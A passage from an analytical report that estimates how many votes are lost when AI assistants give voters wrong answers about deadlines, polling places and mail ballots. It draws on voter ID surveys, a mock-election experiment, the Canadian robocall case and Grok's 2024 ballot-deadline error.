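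The Supreme Court's opinion says that roughly 30 states count at least some ballots that arrive after Election Day, while the Movement Advancement Project counts 14. PBS's *Supreme Court rules states can count late-arriving mailed ballots* (2026) explains that the counts differ because, in just over half of the 30 states, the later date applies only to military and overseas voters. An assistant that leaves out this condition could tell an ordinary voter in one of those states to mail a ballot that will arrive too late.

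For these errors, d depends on how many of the people who believe a wrong date wait until it is too late. The rate at which officials reject mail ballots for lateness does not measure this, because it divides late ballots by all mail ballots, including those that people mailed weeks early. VoteAmerica's *Absentee and mail ballot deadlines* advises voters to mail their ballots at least a week before the deadline, even where ballots only need to be postmarked by the deadline. An answer that included this advice would do much less harm if its date were wrong.

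### When the assistant gives too late a date

Ruth, the hypothetical voter from earlier, heard that registration closed on October 13 when the true date was October 5. Her state has no same-day registration. Suppose that of 100 people in her position who still believe the wrong date on October 5, 60 leave registration until later, 80 percent of those would have met the true deadline, and 70 percent of that group would have voted. Then:

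**0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34**

About a third of these misled people therefore lose a vote. The 60 percent is a judgement, but people do tend to register close to the deadline. In the states without Election Day registration that Street and colleagues studied, more people registered on the last day than on any other. For the same number of searches, their model also predicts about three times as many registrations on a deadline day as on an ordinary weekday, though the margins of error are wide.

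A plausible range for d is 10 to 65 percent. The low end, which suits an error of a day or two in a quiet midterm, assumes that 30 percent wait too long, 60 percent of those would have met the true deadline, and half of those would have voted. The high end, which suits an error of two weeks shortly before a presidential deadline, uses shares of 90, 90 and 80 percent.

In a state with Election Day registration, the same mistake should stop few people from voting, perhaps 0 to 10 percent. It can still do some harm because some voters will learn that they missed the ordinary deadline but not that they can still register at the polls. In Hill's survey, only a minority of each age group in states with same-day registration knew that their state offered it.

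### When the assistant says registration has closed

Daniel, another hypothetical voter, lives in Minnesota and has just moved. On October 29 he asks an assistant whether he can still register, and it tells him that registration closed earlier in the month. In fact, he could register at his polling place on November 3. Many Minnesotans register this way. *Simon said same day registrations would plummet, they went up instead*, from the Center of the American Experiment, a Minnesota think tank, cites 327,414 Election Day registrations in the state in a single election.

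Of 100 people like Daniel who still believe the answer on Election Day, perhaps 80 need to register. The rest are already on the list and can vote as usual. If 65 percent of those 80 would have gone to the polls after a correct answer, then:

**0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52**

The 65 percent is lower than the 80 percent for late registrants because asking whether registration is open takes less commitment than registering. The range of 25 to 75 percent allows for weaker interest in a midterm and stronger interest in a presidential year. The estimate doesn't depend on what Daniel already believed, because L measures the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. Even if he thought registration had closed, a correct answer could have saved his vote.

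The range applies only to people who ask too late to meet the false deadline. If half of the people who receive this wrong answer then register before that date, the average d falls from 52 to 26 percent. In the search data, about a quarter of registration searches over ten weeks came in the final two days, so the share who ask too late is unlikely to be small.

### When the assistant gives the wrong date for a mail ballot

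For mail ballots, the harmful error is telling voters that a postmark by Election Day is enough when the ballot must arrive by then. Suppose that 30 percent of the people who believe this mail their ballots in the last few days, that 80 percent of those ballots arrive too late, and that 95 percent of the late ballots would otherwise have counted. Then d is about 23 percent.

All three shares are assumptions, and the first matters most. If only a tenth post that late and half of their ballots still arrive in time, d is about 5 percent. If 70 percent wait that long and nine in ten of their ballots miss the deadline, d is about 60 percent. The answer may move d towards the higher figure, because a voter told that Election Day is soon enough has less reason to hurry.

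## What false beliefs and deliberate false instructions do to turnout

The research on polling places and deadlines mostly concerns voters who faced a real obstacle, such as a longer trip or closed registration. An assistant's error often creates only a false belief about the rule. The closest evidence therefore comes from people who misunderstood a voting rule on their own or were deliberately misled.

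This evidence relates to two different terms in the harm formula. Surveys of people who already hold a false belief are relevant to d, the vote-loss rate. Studies of false messages include everyone who received one, even people who ignored it, checked it or heard the truth in time, so their results are closer to f, the number of votes lost per misleading answer.

### Texans who thought they lacked identification

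A 2011 Texas law required people voting in person to show one of seven kinds of photo identification. A federal judge struck it down on October 9, 2014, shortly before the general election. An appeals court and the Supreme Court had restored it by October 18, two days before early voting began.

For *The Texas Voter ID Law and the 2014 Election*, Hobby, Jones and colleagues (2015) surveyed 400 registered voters the following March who had not voted in the state's 23rd congressional district. Lack of an accepted ID was a reason for 12.8 percent of them and the main reason for 5.8 percent. But when interviewers asked which documents they had, only 2.7 percent had none of the seven accepted forms of ID. Just 1.0 percent both gave lack of ID as a reason and actually lacked it, and 0.5 percent lacked ID and called it the main reason.

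Most of the people who blamed a missing document therefore had one. Hobby and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding of the law kept 5% to 10% of non-voters from taking part. The district had about 271,000 registered non-voters, so that would be roughly 14,000 to 27,000 people. The winning margin was 2,422 votes.

Those figures are probably much too high, because the reason someone gives for not voting is not necessarily what stopped them. Interviewers read out seven possible reasons and asked respondents whether they agreed with each. The shares who agreed add up to 172 percent, so the average non-voter agreed with nearly two reasons. Someone who was busy, disliked the candidates and thought she lacked the right ID might well have stayed home even if she had known her driver's licence was enough. It is also more comfortable to blame a missing document than to admit a lack of interest,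 especially four months after the election.

The question about the main reason avoids some of this problem, and the survey allows a rough check. Among people who named ID as their main reason, 83 percent could say whom they would have supported for governor, compared with 69 percent of all non-voters and 65 percent of the larger group who merely agreed that ID was a reason. This suggests that some of those who named ID as their main reason wanted to vote. The 5.8 percent is therefore a better guide to lost votes than the 12.8 percent, though it represents only about 23 people.

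### A false belief that voters shared

Three of the researchers surveyed non-voters again after the 2016 election, in the same district and in Harris County, which includes Houston. By then, people without photo ID could vote if they signed a declaration and showed another document, such as a utility bill. The researchers reported on The Monkey Cage (2017), a political science blog, that 98 or 99 percent of non-voters had an acceptable photo ID. Even so, 17 percent in Harris County and 15 percent in the 23rd district gave the lack of one as a reason for not voting, though fewer than 2 percent called it the main reason. The drop from 5.8 percent in the earlier survey may mean that the softer rule deterred fewer people, or that answers about main reasons are unstable.

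Few non-voters understood the new rule. When offered three descriptions of it, 21 percent in Harris County and 18 percent in the 23rd district picked the correct one, which is worse than random guessing. About six in ten believed that every voter had to show photo ID. Three-quarters thought that a driver's licence had to be unexpired, but Texas accepted licences for four years after they expired.

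The University of Houston's summary, *The Texas Voter ID Law and the 2016 Election*, states that this confusion kept some people from voting. The researchers were more cautious in their article, which says the survey cannot determine whether misunderstandings lowered turnout.

Their caution is justified, because people who voted were confused too. In a separate survey of Harris County residents who had voted, 56 percent believed that everyone needed photo ID, almost the same as the 58 percent of non-voters. Since 61 percent of the county's registered voters cast a ballot, these figures imply turnout of about 60 percent among people with the false belief and 62 percent among everyone else, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

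A different comparison from the same surveys gives a far larger gap. Forty percent of voters knew the correct rule, compared with 21 percent of non-voters, which implies turnout of 75 percent among people who knew it and 54 percent among people who did not. But knowing the rule probably doesn't cause most of that gap, because people who vote see the rules applied at the polls, and people who follow politics are more likely both to know the rules and to vote.

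The belief that everyone needs photo ID seems to have done little harm because nearly everyone had it. A voter who thinks she must bring her driver's licence brings it and votes.

An incomplete list of accepted documents can do more damage. In the 23rd district in 2014, 89.9 percent of non-voters had a valid Texas driver's licence, while 97.3 percent had at least one accepted document. If an assistant mentioned only the licence, about 7 in 100 of these non-voters could wrongly conclude that they could not vote. Fewer than 7 votes would be lost per 100 answers, because some of those people would have stayed home anyway.

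A false rule about eligibility is even more dangerous, because the voter cannot comply with it. Someone in Nevada with a criminal conviction who believes that restoring voting rights takes a long process, as one assistant implied, cannot solve the problem by bringing a document. For people who accept such an answer, d is close to the share who would have voted if they had known the truth.

In Harris County, 15 percent of Latino non-voters knew the voter ID rule, compared with 24 percent of white and 28 percent of Black non-voters, and Latino respondents were more likely to think it was stricter than it was. AI assistants leave out more conditions and exceptions when they answer in Spanish, so their errors may reinforce a misunderstanding some Spanish-speaking voters already have.

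### A mock election that somebody "cancelled"

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show what would have happened if people had known the truth. But sending false instructions to real voters is unethical, and in some states a crime. In *Keeping Out the Vote*, Barton describes asking a university for permission to run such an experiment in a student government election. Administrators refused to let anyone "tamper" with the vote, so Barton organized a mock election alongside Virginia's 2009 race for governor.

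The 380 students who registered could vote online for the real candidates, and those who voted entered a draw for $1,000. Barton randomly divided them into four groups of 95. One group received no experimental message. Another received an email early on Election Day with the subject line "Election Cancelled", from a sender with no previous connection to the election. A third received only a warning about voter suppression, sent six days before the vote, and the fourth received both the warning and the false notice.

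| Message | Students who voted, out of 95 | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11.6% |
| False notice | 6 | 6.3% |
| Warning | 12 | 12.6% |
| Warning, then false notice | 11 | 11.6% |

Barton says the false notice cut turnout by half, but the difference is five students. The one-sided p-value is 0.10, so if the notice had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A 95 percent confidence interval for the change in turnout, calculated from the counts, runs from a drop of 13 percentage points to a rise of 3.

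Students who received the warning before the false notice voted at the same rate as students who received neither. This is encouraging and fits psychological research on memory, where warnings made people more resistant to misinformation. However, the gap between warned and unwarned recipients of the false notice is the same five students, so the evidence that the warning worked is no stronger than the evidence that the notice did harm.

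The harm appeared mainly among students who were not studying politics or government. In that group, the false notice lowered turnout by about 8 points, or nearly 10 after adjustment for age and other characteristics. Politics students showed no significant difference. This pattern is plausible because people who follow an election closely are more likely to know that it hasn't been cancelled. However, splitting a small sample also makes chance findings more likely.

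How far the result applies to real elections depends on what the students stood to lose. Barton starts from a standard model in which a person votes when:

**pB + D > C**

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit to the voter if her candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of voting, and C is the time, effort and attention that voting takes. In the mock election, p was zero because the vote had no legal effect. The prize draw replaced most of D, and C was little more than the effort of remembering to log on.

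The students had little at stake, so they had less reason than real voters to question the notice, and the experiment may exaggerate the harm. But they could check the notice very easily by opening the election website, which would make the harm smaller than in a real election. Some students probably never opened the email, whereas a person who asks an assistant a question usually reads the answer and is more likely to trust it than a message from a stranger.

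The low turnout affects how the result translates into f. Only about 12 percent of the students would have voted without the notice, so it could not cost many votes per recipient. The loss was 5 votes per 100 recipients, but that was about 45 percent of the votes the group would otherwise have cast. If 60 percent of recipients had been ready to vote and the notice had deterred the same proportion of them, then:

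**0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27**

This would be 27 lost votes per 100 recipients. The calculation is based on five students and assumes that committed voters are as easily misled as people entering a prize draw, so it works better as an upper bound than as a central estimate.

### The robocalls in Canada's 2011 election

The best-known attempt to measure deliberate deception in a real election comes from Canada. On the morning of the federal election of May 2, 2011, voters in Guelph, Ontario, received automated calls, supposedly from Elections Canada, the national election agency, falsely telling them that their polling station had moved. CP24's *Convicted robocaller Sona handed 9 months in jail* puts the number of calls at about 6,700 and reports that a judge jailed Michael Sona, a former Conservative staff member, for his part in the scheme.

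After journalists reported on the investigation in February 2012, people in other electoral districts said they had received similar calls. In *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, Cornwall and Kessler (2012) looked for an effect on turnout using a list of 27 districts with early allegations, out of 308 nationwide.

Simply comparing the 27 districts with the others would have been misleading, because turnout was higher in the 27. Many of them had close races, which attract more voters and would also attract anyone trying to change the result. Cornwall and Kessler therefore compared polling stations within the same district. The callers appeared to target people who did not support the Conservatives. If the calls worked, turnout should have fallen most at polling stations with many opposition voters, and this pattern should have been stronger in the 27 districts than elsewhere.

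Their model for turnout at each polling station was:

**Y = γ + β₁Y₂₀₀₈ + β₂O + β₃(R × O) + ε**

Y is a polling station's turnout in 2011, and Y₂₀₀₈ is its turnout in the previous election. O is the share of its 2008 vote that went to parties other than the Conservatives. R is 1 in districts on the list and 0 elsewhere, γ is a separate constant for each district, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. β₃ should measure the effect of the calls.

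Cornwall and Kessler estimated β₃ at −0.051. Compared with turnout at a station where everyone had voted Conservative, turnout at a station where everyone had voted for the opposition would therefore have fallen 5.1 percentage points more in the listed districts than in other districts. The opposition's average share in the listed districts was 60 percent, so the estimated overall loss is about 3 points. With 83,268 registered voters in the average listed district, that is roughly 2,500 lost votes, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1,000. In their VoxEU article *Misinformation and elections*, Cornwall and Kessler put the loss at 2,700 votes and warn that the calls may have coincided with more intense campaigning that the data do not capture.

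### Testing the Canadian estimate

The result depends heavily on which districts count as affected. When Cornwall and Kessler used a list of 57 districts from three days later, β₃ shrank to −0.008. With a list of 77 from March, it was −0.007. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. They argue that later reports are less reliable because by then people had heard about the scandal on the news.

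Adding unaffected districts to the list would dilute a real effect. If the calls had lowered turnout only in the original 27 districts, the estimate for 77 districts should be about 27/77 of the original estimate, or −0.018. The actual estimate is less than half of that, but its margin of error includes both −0.018 and zero, so the later lists weaken the finding without refuting it.

A check on an earlier election casts more doubt on the 2011 estimate. Cornwall and Kessler applied the same model to turnout in 2008, when only one district had any allegation of such calls, and found an "effect" of −0.061 in the listed districts. That is slightly larger than the 2011 estimate, although less precise and not significant at the 5 percent level. Opposition areas in these districts may simply have had a different turnout pattern from opposition areas elsewhere.

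Cornwall and Kessler suggest instead that the callers may have chosen districts based on their 2008 results, which would make 2008 a poor test. They also show that polling stations where turnout fell in 2008 tended to recover in 2011, so the earlier decline was not part of a steady trend. Both defences are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions about how the callers chose their targets.

Another check offers only weak reassurance. The calls should not have affected people who had voted early, and Cornwall and Kessler found no significant effect at advance, absentee and mobile polls. But the estimate was −0.175, more than three times the main result, and its margin of error was so large that the check was unlikely to find a significant effect even if one existed.

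The size of the claimed loss is also hard to reconcile with the number of people who received calls. If a tenth of voters in a district received one, a 3-point fall in turnout would mean the calls prevented 30 votes per 100 recipients. In a national poll, only 4 percent of Canadians strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about where to vote. If the share was the same in the listed districts, the calls would have to have prevented 75 votes per 100 recipients. Average turnout was about 61 percent, so the recipients would not have cast that many votes even without the calls, unless the callers reached people who were unusually likely to vote.

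The complaints do not suggest that the share was higher in the listed districts than nationally, though it could have been. The Canadian Press' *Five things to note from the Elections Canada report on robocalls* (2014) gives 379 complainants in Guelph, 34 in the district with the next highest number, and five or fewer in three-quarters of districts. Guelph had about one complainant for every 18 calls. At that rate, 34 complainants would correspond to about 600 calls. Even if people elsewhere were only a quarter as likely to complain, the total would be about 2,400 calls, fewer than the 2,500 votes that an average listed district supposedly lost to the calls.

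### What the court and the commissioner found

Eight voters asked Canada's Federal Court (2013) to annul the 2011 election results in six districts. The judge found that somebody had made misleading calls across the country to suppress votes, but that outside Guelph the effort was "thinly scattered". He refused to annul any of the results because the voters had not shown that the calls changed any of them.

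Their main evidence of lost votes was an automated telephone survey that EKOS, a polling firm, ran about 11 months after the election. Of 2,872 people in the six districts, 117 remembered a call telling them that their polling station had moved, and 39 said a call had caused them not to vote. At face value, that is one in three. However, the judgment's percentages for individual districts fit a larger base, the roughly 480 people who remembered any call about where their polling station was, and with that base the share is 8 percent.

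Some of the 39 had also said in the survey that they voted. An expert for the Conservative members of parliament would have excluded more than half of the relevant respondents as mistaken or lying. The judge thought her evidence too argumentative, but noted that nobody had satisfactorily explained the contradiction. If half of the 39 stayed home because of a call, the calls kept between 4 and 17 percent of recipients from voting, depending on the denominator used.

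Even that range may be too high. More people in the comparison districts, which had few complaints, reported that a call had stopped them from voting. The pollster attributed this to voters in close races being harder to discourage. But people in both groups may have been using the calls as an excuse for not voting, as some Texans may have used ID.

A separate investigation found less wrongdoing than the court had. The Commissioner of Canada Elections' *Summary investigation report on robocalls* (2014) examined complaints from every district except Guelph. According to Global News' *Elections commissioner halting robocalls probe*, the commissioner found no evidence of an organized scheme or of intent to deceive. However, he could not compel testimony, and some witnesses did not fully cooperate.

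He did find that some voters had received a wrong address by accident. The Conservative Party had made calls about polling stations knowing that a small percentage of people would hear incorrect information. These calls resemble an assistant's errors more closely than the fraud in Guelph does, because they could send a voter to the wrong place without anyone intending it. The listed districts are also a poor measure of deliberate deception, since people may have complained about either kind of call.

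The Guelph calls themselves are better documented, but they do not give a clean estimate either. If each of the 6,700 calls lowered the recipient's chance of voting by the 8 points estimated earlier for a wrong polling-place address, the calls would have prevented about 540 votes. A loss of 2,500 would require 37 lost votes per 100 calls, not counting other people in the same household who heard the message.

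### The imitation of President Biden

The robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary adds little to the estimate. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) quotes the message as saying "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". Some voters may have decided that the primary was unimportant, which is not a belief about procedure. Others may have been misled about procedure and believed, as prosecutors alleged, that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

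The case led to conflicting legal results. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that a jury acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he admitted organizing the calls to thousands of voters. Five months later, a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, according to the Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The League of Women Voters, which brought the lawsuit, reports that the court found violations of the Voting Rights Act and three other laws.

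Nobody appears to have measured how the calls affected turnout. Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number the callers gave out, told the Granite Post that "we'll never know" how many people stayed home. A statewide comparison would probably miss the effect. If 5,000 people had received the call and it had deterred a tenth of them, the loss would be 500 votes, which is small compared with the usual change in turnout between primaries. A researcher would need the list of numbers called, and would then have to compare those people's voting records with the records of a similar group who weren't called.

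### Bounds on the loss per misleading answer

The table compares the studies by how many votes a false belief or message would prevent per 100 people. The last three rows depend on assumptions that the original researchers did not make.

| Evidence | False belief or message | Votes lost per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Harris County, 2016 (The Monkey Cage) | Every voter must show photo ID | about 2 |
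| Mock election, as measured (Barton) | The election is cancelled | 5 |
| Mock election, if 60 percent would have voted | The election is cancelled | 27 |
| Survey in six Canadian districts, with half of the reports excluded (Federal Court) | The polling station has moved | 4 to 17 |
| Canadian turnout, if a tenth of voters received calls (Cornwall and Kessler) | The polling station has moved | 30 |

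Together, these studies support a range for f of about 0.01 to 0.3, or 1 to 30 lost votes per 100 misleading answers. The lower figure starts from the 2-point gap in Harris County, which concerns people who already held the false belief, so we multiply it by the reliance rate, r. With the earlier central estimate of 60 percent for r and no correction from other sources, f is 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

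On the current evidence, some errors may have no effect on turnout, such as a false ID rule in a place where every voter has the document. It is implausible that misleading answers as a whole have no effect, because a voter who believes a false election date that falls after the real one will miss her chance to vote, even if no study is large enough to detect it.

The upper figure comes from the mock election, adjusted for higher turnout, and from the Canadian estimate with a tenth of voters called. Their agreement does not strongly confirm it, because the mock election figure depends on five students and the Canadian estimate on a result that failed an important test. But the earlier estimate for voters wrongly told late in the campaign that registration has closed gives a similar value. With d at 52 percent, r at 60 percent and no corrections, f is 0.6 × 0.52, or 0.31.

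Some individual errors, such as giving a date after the election, could exceed 0.3. That figure is meant as an upper bound on the average across many misleading answers, most of which are less damaging.

Deliberate deception differs from an assistant's error in ways that could raise or lower f. People who place false calls can choose the last day of the campaign, when there is little time for a correction, while many voters ask assistants weeks earlier. But people may hang up on a caller or distrust a stranger, while an assistant answers a question the voter chose to ask. The Guelph calls also caused enough confusion that people complained on Election Day. Wrong answers in private conversations may attract no such attention, so the voter may be most likely to learn the truth from an unrelated source, such as a postcard from the election office.

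## Other sources of voting information as correction and as alternative

Besides AI assistants, voters get election information from mail sent by election offices, texts from campaigns, and relatives who mention when they plan to vote. These sources can correct a voter whom an assistant has misled, which lowers the uncorrected share, u. Voters would have used these same sources if the assistant did not exist, and the sources are also sometimes wrong.

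The earlier estimates of the vote-loss rate, d, already account for many of the remedies available at the polls, such as poll workers redirecting voters and same-day registration. To avoid counting those remedies twice, u covers only corrections that reach voters before they act on the error or before the true deadline passes.

### Before the deadline

Many voters receive official election mail without asking for it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed 1,463 California voters in October 2024, and 89 percent said they had received the state's official voter guide, which covers election procedures as well as ballot measures. Of those recipients, 54 percent usually or always read it, and 29 percent read only a few pages. About 48 percent of the whole sample therefore read it regularly. The share among all Californians is probably lower, because the participants came from an online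 survey company and were mostly well educated. The guide was 144 pages long, so even a regular reader could miss the line that contradicts an assistant's answer.

The bigger weakness of official mail is that it depends on the voter list. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) found that states sent nearly 40 million confirmation notices before the 2024 election to check whether registered voters were still eligible at the same address. Voters did not return nearly 70 percent of them. Some will have read the notice without replying, but about a quarter of the notices went to people who may have moved, and many of those people had probably left the address. First-time voters who have never registered aren't on the list. New voters and recent movers, who are the most likely to need an assistant's answer, are therefore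 the least likely to get a letter that corrects any error in it.

Campaigns usually work from the same list, and their messages can be wrong too, as some of the Conservative Party's calls were in Canada in 2011. Friends and colleagues can reach people who are missing from the list, but they tend to know the rules from the last time they voted.

Voters also have to believe a correction. A voter who has heard two different dates may look up the right one or may trust the assistant. Barton's experiment with warnings was too small to provide a correction rate.

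### At the polling place

A voter who has a problem at the polling place can often cast a provisional ballot. Voters cast 1,736,209 of them in the 2024 general election, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, whose figures cover the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Officials counted 73.8 percent at least in part and rejected 25.1 percent.

That success rate overstates misled voters' chances. About a quarter of the ballots came from people registering the same day they voted, and ten states routinely use provisional ballots for same-day registration. Another 14 percent came from people who had received a mail ballot but went to vote in person without handing it in. Officials probably counted most ballots from both groups. Someone who missed the registration deadline because of a wrong date has much worse odds. Officials rejected roughly 230,000 ballots,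 52.2 percent of those rejected, because the voter was not registered in the state.

In Ohio, which has no same-day registration, officials rejected about one in four provisional ballots in 2024. All Voting is Local, an advocacy group, reports that 22,559 of the 34,364 rejected ballots came from people who were not registered in the state and 7,053 from people who had not provided the required identification. Fewer than 5,000 were rejected for all other reasons, including voting in the wrong place.

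Nationally, 6.3 percent of provisional ballots, or about 109,000, came from people who did not live in the precinct where they tried to vote. Of the states that use provisional ballots, slightly more than half reject a ballot cast in the wrong precinct, 40 percent count it in part, and about 8 percent count it in full. Ballotpedia's *Provisional ballot laws by state* lists 20 states that counted such ballots in part as of November 2025, and only Maine as counting them in full. If wrong-precinct ballots are equally common under each rule, a misdirected voter who casts one has roughly an even chance of having the whole ballot rejected.

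Sending a voter to the right precinct is usually better than issuing a ballot that officials will not count, and MIT Election Lab asks whether poll workers should insist on it more often. About three-quarters of states include provisional ballots in poll-worker training, but the commission's list of common training topics has no separate entry for redirecting voters.

The earlier estimate of an 8-point loss from a wrong polling-place address did not include votes lost through provisional ballots. If one in ten misdirected voters casts a provisional ballot instead of going to the right place, and half of those ballots are not counted, the extra loss is 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 4 points. The 0.75 is the share of the group that the earlier estimate assumed would have voted in person. The total loss of about 12 points is still within the earlier range of 2 to 20.

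A wrong polling place address does less harm in places that use vote centres, where people from many precincts can vote. A voter sent to the wrong vote centre in the right county can still vote there. In 2024, almost 70 percent of states let at least some jurisdictions use vote centres, compared with about 31 percent in 2018.

Same-day registration is the most complete remedy for a missed registration deadline. Twenty-nine states and territories allowed some form of it in 2024, including 23 that allowed it on Election Day. This total is higher than the one given earlier because it includes territories and limited versions, such as Alaska's, which covers only the presidential race. Voters used same-day registration 2,627,300 times, about 60 percent of them on Election Day.

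Election Day registration may also reduce the number of failed provisional ballots. Massachusetts, which lacks it, rejected two-thirds of its provisional ballots in 2024. In Maryland, which has it, Baltimore City rejected 3.4 percent and Baltimore County 2.2 percent, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Updated Official Provisional Voting*, though Baltimore City counted another third only in part. But provisional ballots made up 4.8 percent of the votes counted in Maryland in 2024 and only 0.1 percent in Massachusetts, so Maryland probably gives them to many people whose registration is easy to confirm.

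About 28 percent of the states that require identification let voters who arrive without the right document sign a statement of identity, with no further action required. In 44 percent, these voters must come back with a document before their ballot can count. If an AI assistant wrongly tells a voter to bring nothing, the voter may therefore lose a few minutes in one state and have to make a second trip in another.

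### Repairing a mail ballot

In 2024, election officials counted 98.8 percent of the mail ballots that voters returned, and 1.5 percent entered the cure process, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). Voters fixed 54.3 percent of the ballots in that process, with shares ranging from 21.4 percent in the District of Columbia to 94.8 percent in Maryland.

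Curing can help a voter whom an assistant misled about signatures or paperwork. Among states that allow it, 86 percent let voters supply a missing signature, but only 21 percent let them fix a missing witness signature. Most of these states notify voters by mail, email or phone. The notice can also correct a wrong answer about the repair deadline, such as the one five assistants gave for Arizona. But about 30 percent of these states require the repair by Election Day, which leaves little time for someone who votes late.

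Voters cannot cure a ballot that arrived after the deadline. Lateness accounted for 17.8 percent of rejected mail ballots in 2024, or roughly 104,000. A voter who believed that a postmark was enough will usually learn of the mistake too late to fix it, if at all.

All of these remedies begin when a voter goes to a polling place or returns a ballot. Daniel, the discouraged voter in Minnesota, does neither, so he never meets the poll worker who could register him in minutes. He has also stopped asking about voting, so someone would have to tell him before the polls close that he can still register.

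### Grok's ballot deadlines in 2024

An assistant's developer can also correct an error, though usually only for people who ask later. The best-documented case involves Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Within hours after President Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024, people were sharing a Grok answer that began, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election." The answer named Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

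Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reports that Grok told users Kamala Harris had missed the deadlines for changing the candidates on the ballot in nine states. The answer was wrong for all nine, according to a letter to Musk published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Because these deadlines were not for registering or voting, the error was not procedural misinformation in the sense used here. Still, a voter who saw only the opening sentence of the answer could have thought it was too late to vote, which would have made it a discouraging error.

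Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but posts repeating its false answer reached millions of people. Grok kept giving that answer until July 31, ten days after it first appeared. On August 5, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk, asking him to have Grok send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. The National Association of Secretaries of State runs the site.

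X chose a different official site, Vote.gov. By August 26, Grok was displaying a notice above its election answers that directed users there, according to *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* (Fernando, 2024). The five officials welcomed the change. The notice gives voters a place to check Grok's answers, but it doesn't make those answers more accurate. Grok had already displayed a disclaimer that users should verify its information, but the false answer still spread.

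The delay did little harm in July, when voters still had months to learn the truth. A ten-day delay in early October could have included the registration deadline in many states. This error was unusually visible because people posted it publicly and it concerned the biggest news story in the country. A wrong answer about one county's polling places, given in private conversations, could easily go uncorrected for longer. Even when a developer fixes such an answer, the people who already received it may never find out.

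### Estimating the uncorrected share

None of this evidence measures u directly, so it has to come from rough estimates of how often each source corrects a voter in time. Let m be the chance that official mail does so, c the chance that a campaign does, and p the chance that other people or the news do. If the three work independently, then:

**u = (1 − m) × (1 − c) × (1 − p)**

For a voter given the wrong polling place, m might be 25 percent, about half the share of the California sample who regularly read the voter guide. It is lower than that share because a reader also has to notice the relevant detail and believe it. If c is 10 percent and p is 20 percent, u is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.54.

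The table applies the same method to other errors. All the chances are judgements. Doubling them gives the low end of each range, and halving them gives the high end.

| Error | m | c | p | u | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline too late | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Mail-ballot deadline too late | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Wrong polling place | 25% | 10% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.25–0.75 |
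| Wrong date for a general election | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0.18 | 0–0.5 |
| Discouraging error | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.65–0.9 |

Official mail gets a low value for registration deadlines because many people who need to register are not on the voter list or have moved. It gets a higher value for mail ballots because mail voters receive an official envelope, normally with return instructions. Discouraged voters get the lowest chances of correction because they have little reason to read about an election they think they cannot vote in.

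The date of a general election is the easiest fact to correct, since news reports, campaign messages and conversations all mention it. After allowing for corrections, giving a voter a date after the election therefore does about as much harm as giving out three wrong addresses, rather than nine or ten. Primaries and local elections get less attention, so u for a wrong date could be several times higher in those elections.

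The formula probably makes u somewhat too low, because the three sources overlap. People who read official mail also tend to follow the news and talk about politics, while others get information from none of these sources. Timing also matters, because a voter who asks about the registration deadline six weeks ahead and gets a wrong answer has far more chances to be corrected than Ruth, who asked five days before the true deadline.

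For misleading answers as a whole, a reasonable central value of u is 0.7, with a range of 0.45 to 0.8. This assumes that half of these answers are discouraging and that the other half is split evenly among the first three errors in the table. In the 2026 audit, roughly half of the wrong answers to the four worst questions were discouraging.

### How accurate the alternatives are

Without an assistant, voters would read an official website, call an election office, ask a friend or rely on what they already believe. Any of these sources can be wrong, but estimating the votes lost through an assistant's errors means comparing the assistant with a source that is always right.

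Official websites vary in how well they explain the rules. In *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?*, Rawte, Scott and colleagues (2024) collected questions and answers from the election sites of all 50 states. They scored each state on how easy the text was to read, how closely answers matched their questions, how positive the wording was, and how well the topics covered what voters need. They classed 12 percent of states as leaders and 8 percent as laggards.

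The study calls a state a leader if it scores at least one standard deviation above the average and a laggard if it scores at least one below, so a state could be a laggard even if every site were good. Positive wording has little to do with whether an answer is useful, and none of the measures tests whether it is accurate. The study therefore does not provide an error rate to compare with an assistant's.

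An accurate official answer can mislead. Georgia's answer about registration deadlines began, "You can register any time." It then explained that voters must register at least 30 days before an election to vote in it. Someone who read only the first sentence could miss the deadline. Georgia's text was among the easiest in the country to read, yet this answer made the rule harder to understand. California's text was among the hardest, but the researchers used its more detailed answer on deadlines as an example from a leading state.

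Official sources can also be incomplete. For example, the federal list of mail-ballot deadline changes was incomplete for Ohio. An assistant that copies an official mistake does no additional harm to a voter who would otherwise have read the same page.

Knowledge passed between friends is probably less reliable where the law has changed quickly. Among states that restrict voting after a conviction, 38.5 percent extended the restriction through probation or parole in 2024, down 24.3 percentage points from 2020, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. Some of the drop may reflect changes in how states answered the survey, but a person relying on four-year-old information could easily get the rule wrong. A correct "yes, you can vote again" may also be incomplete, because many states require people to register again after they regain the right.

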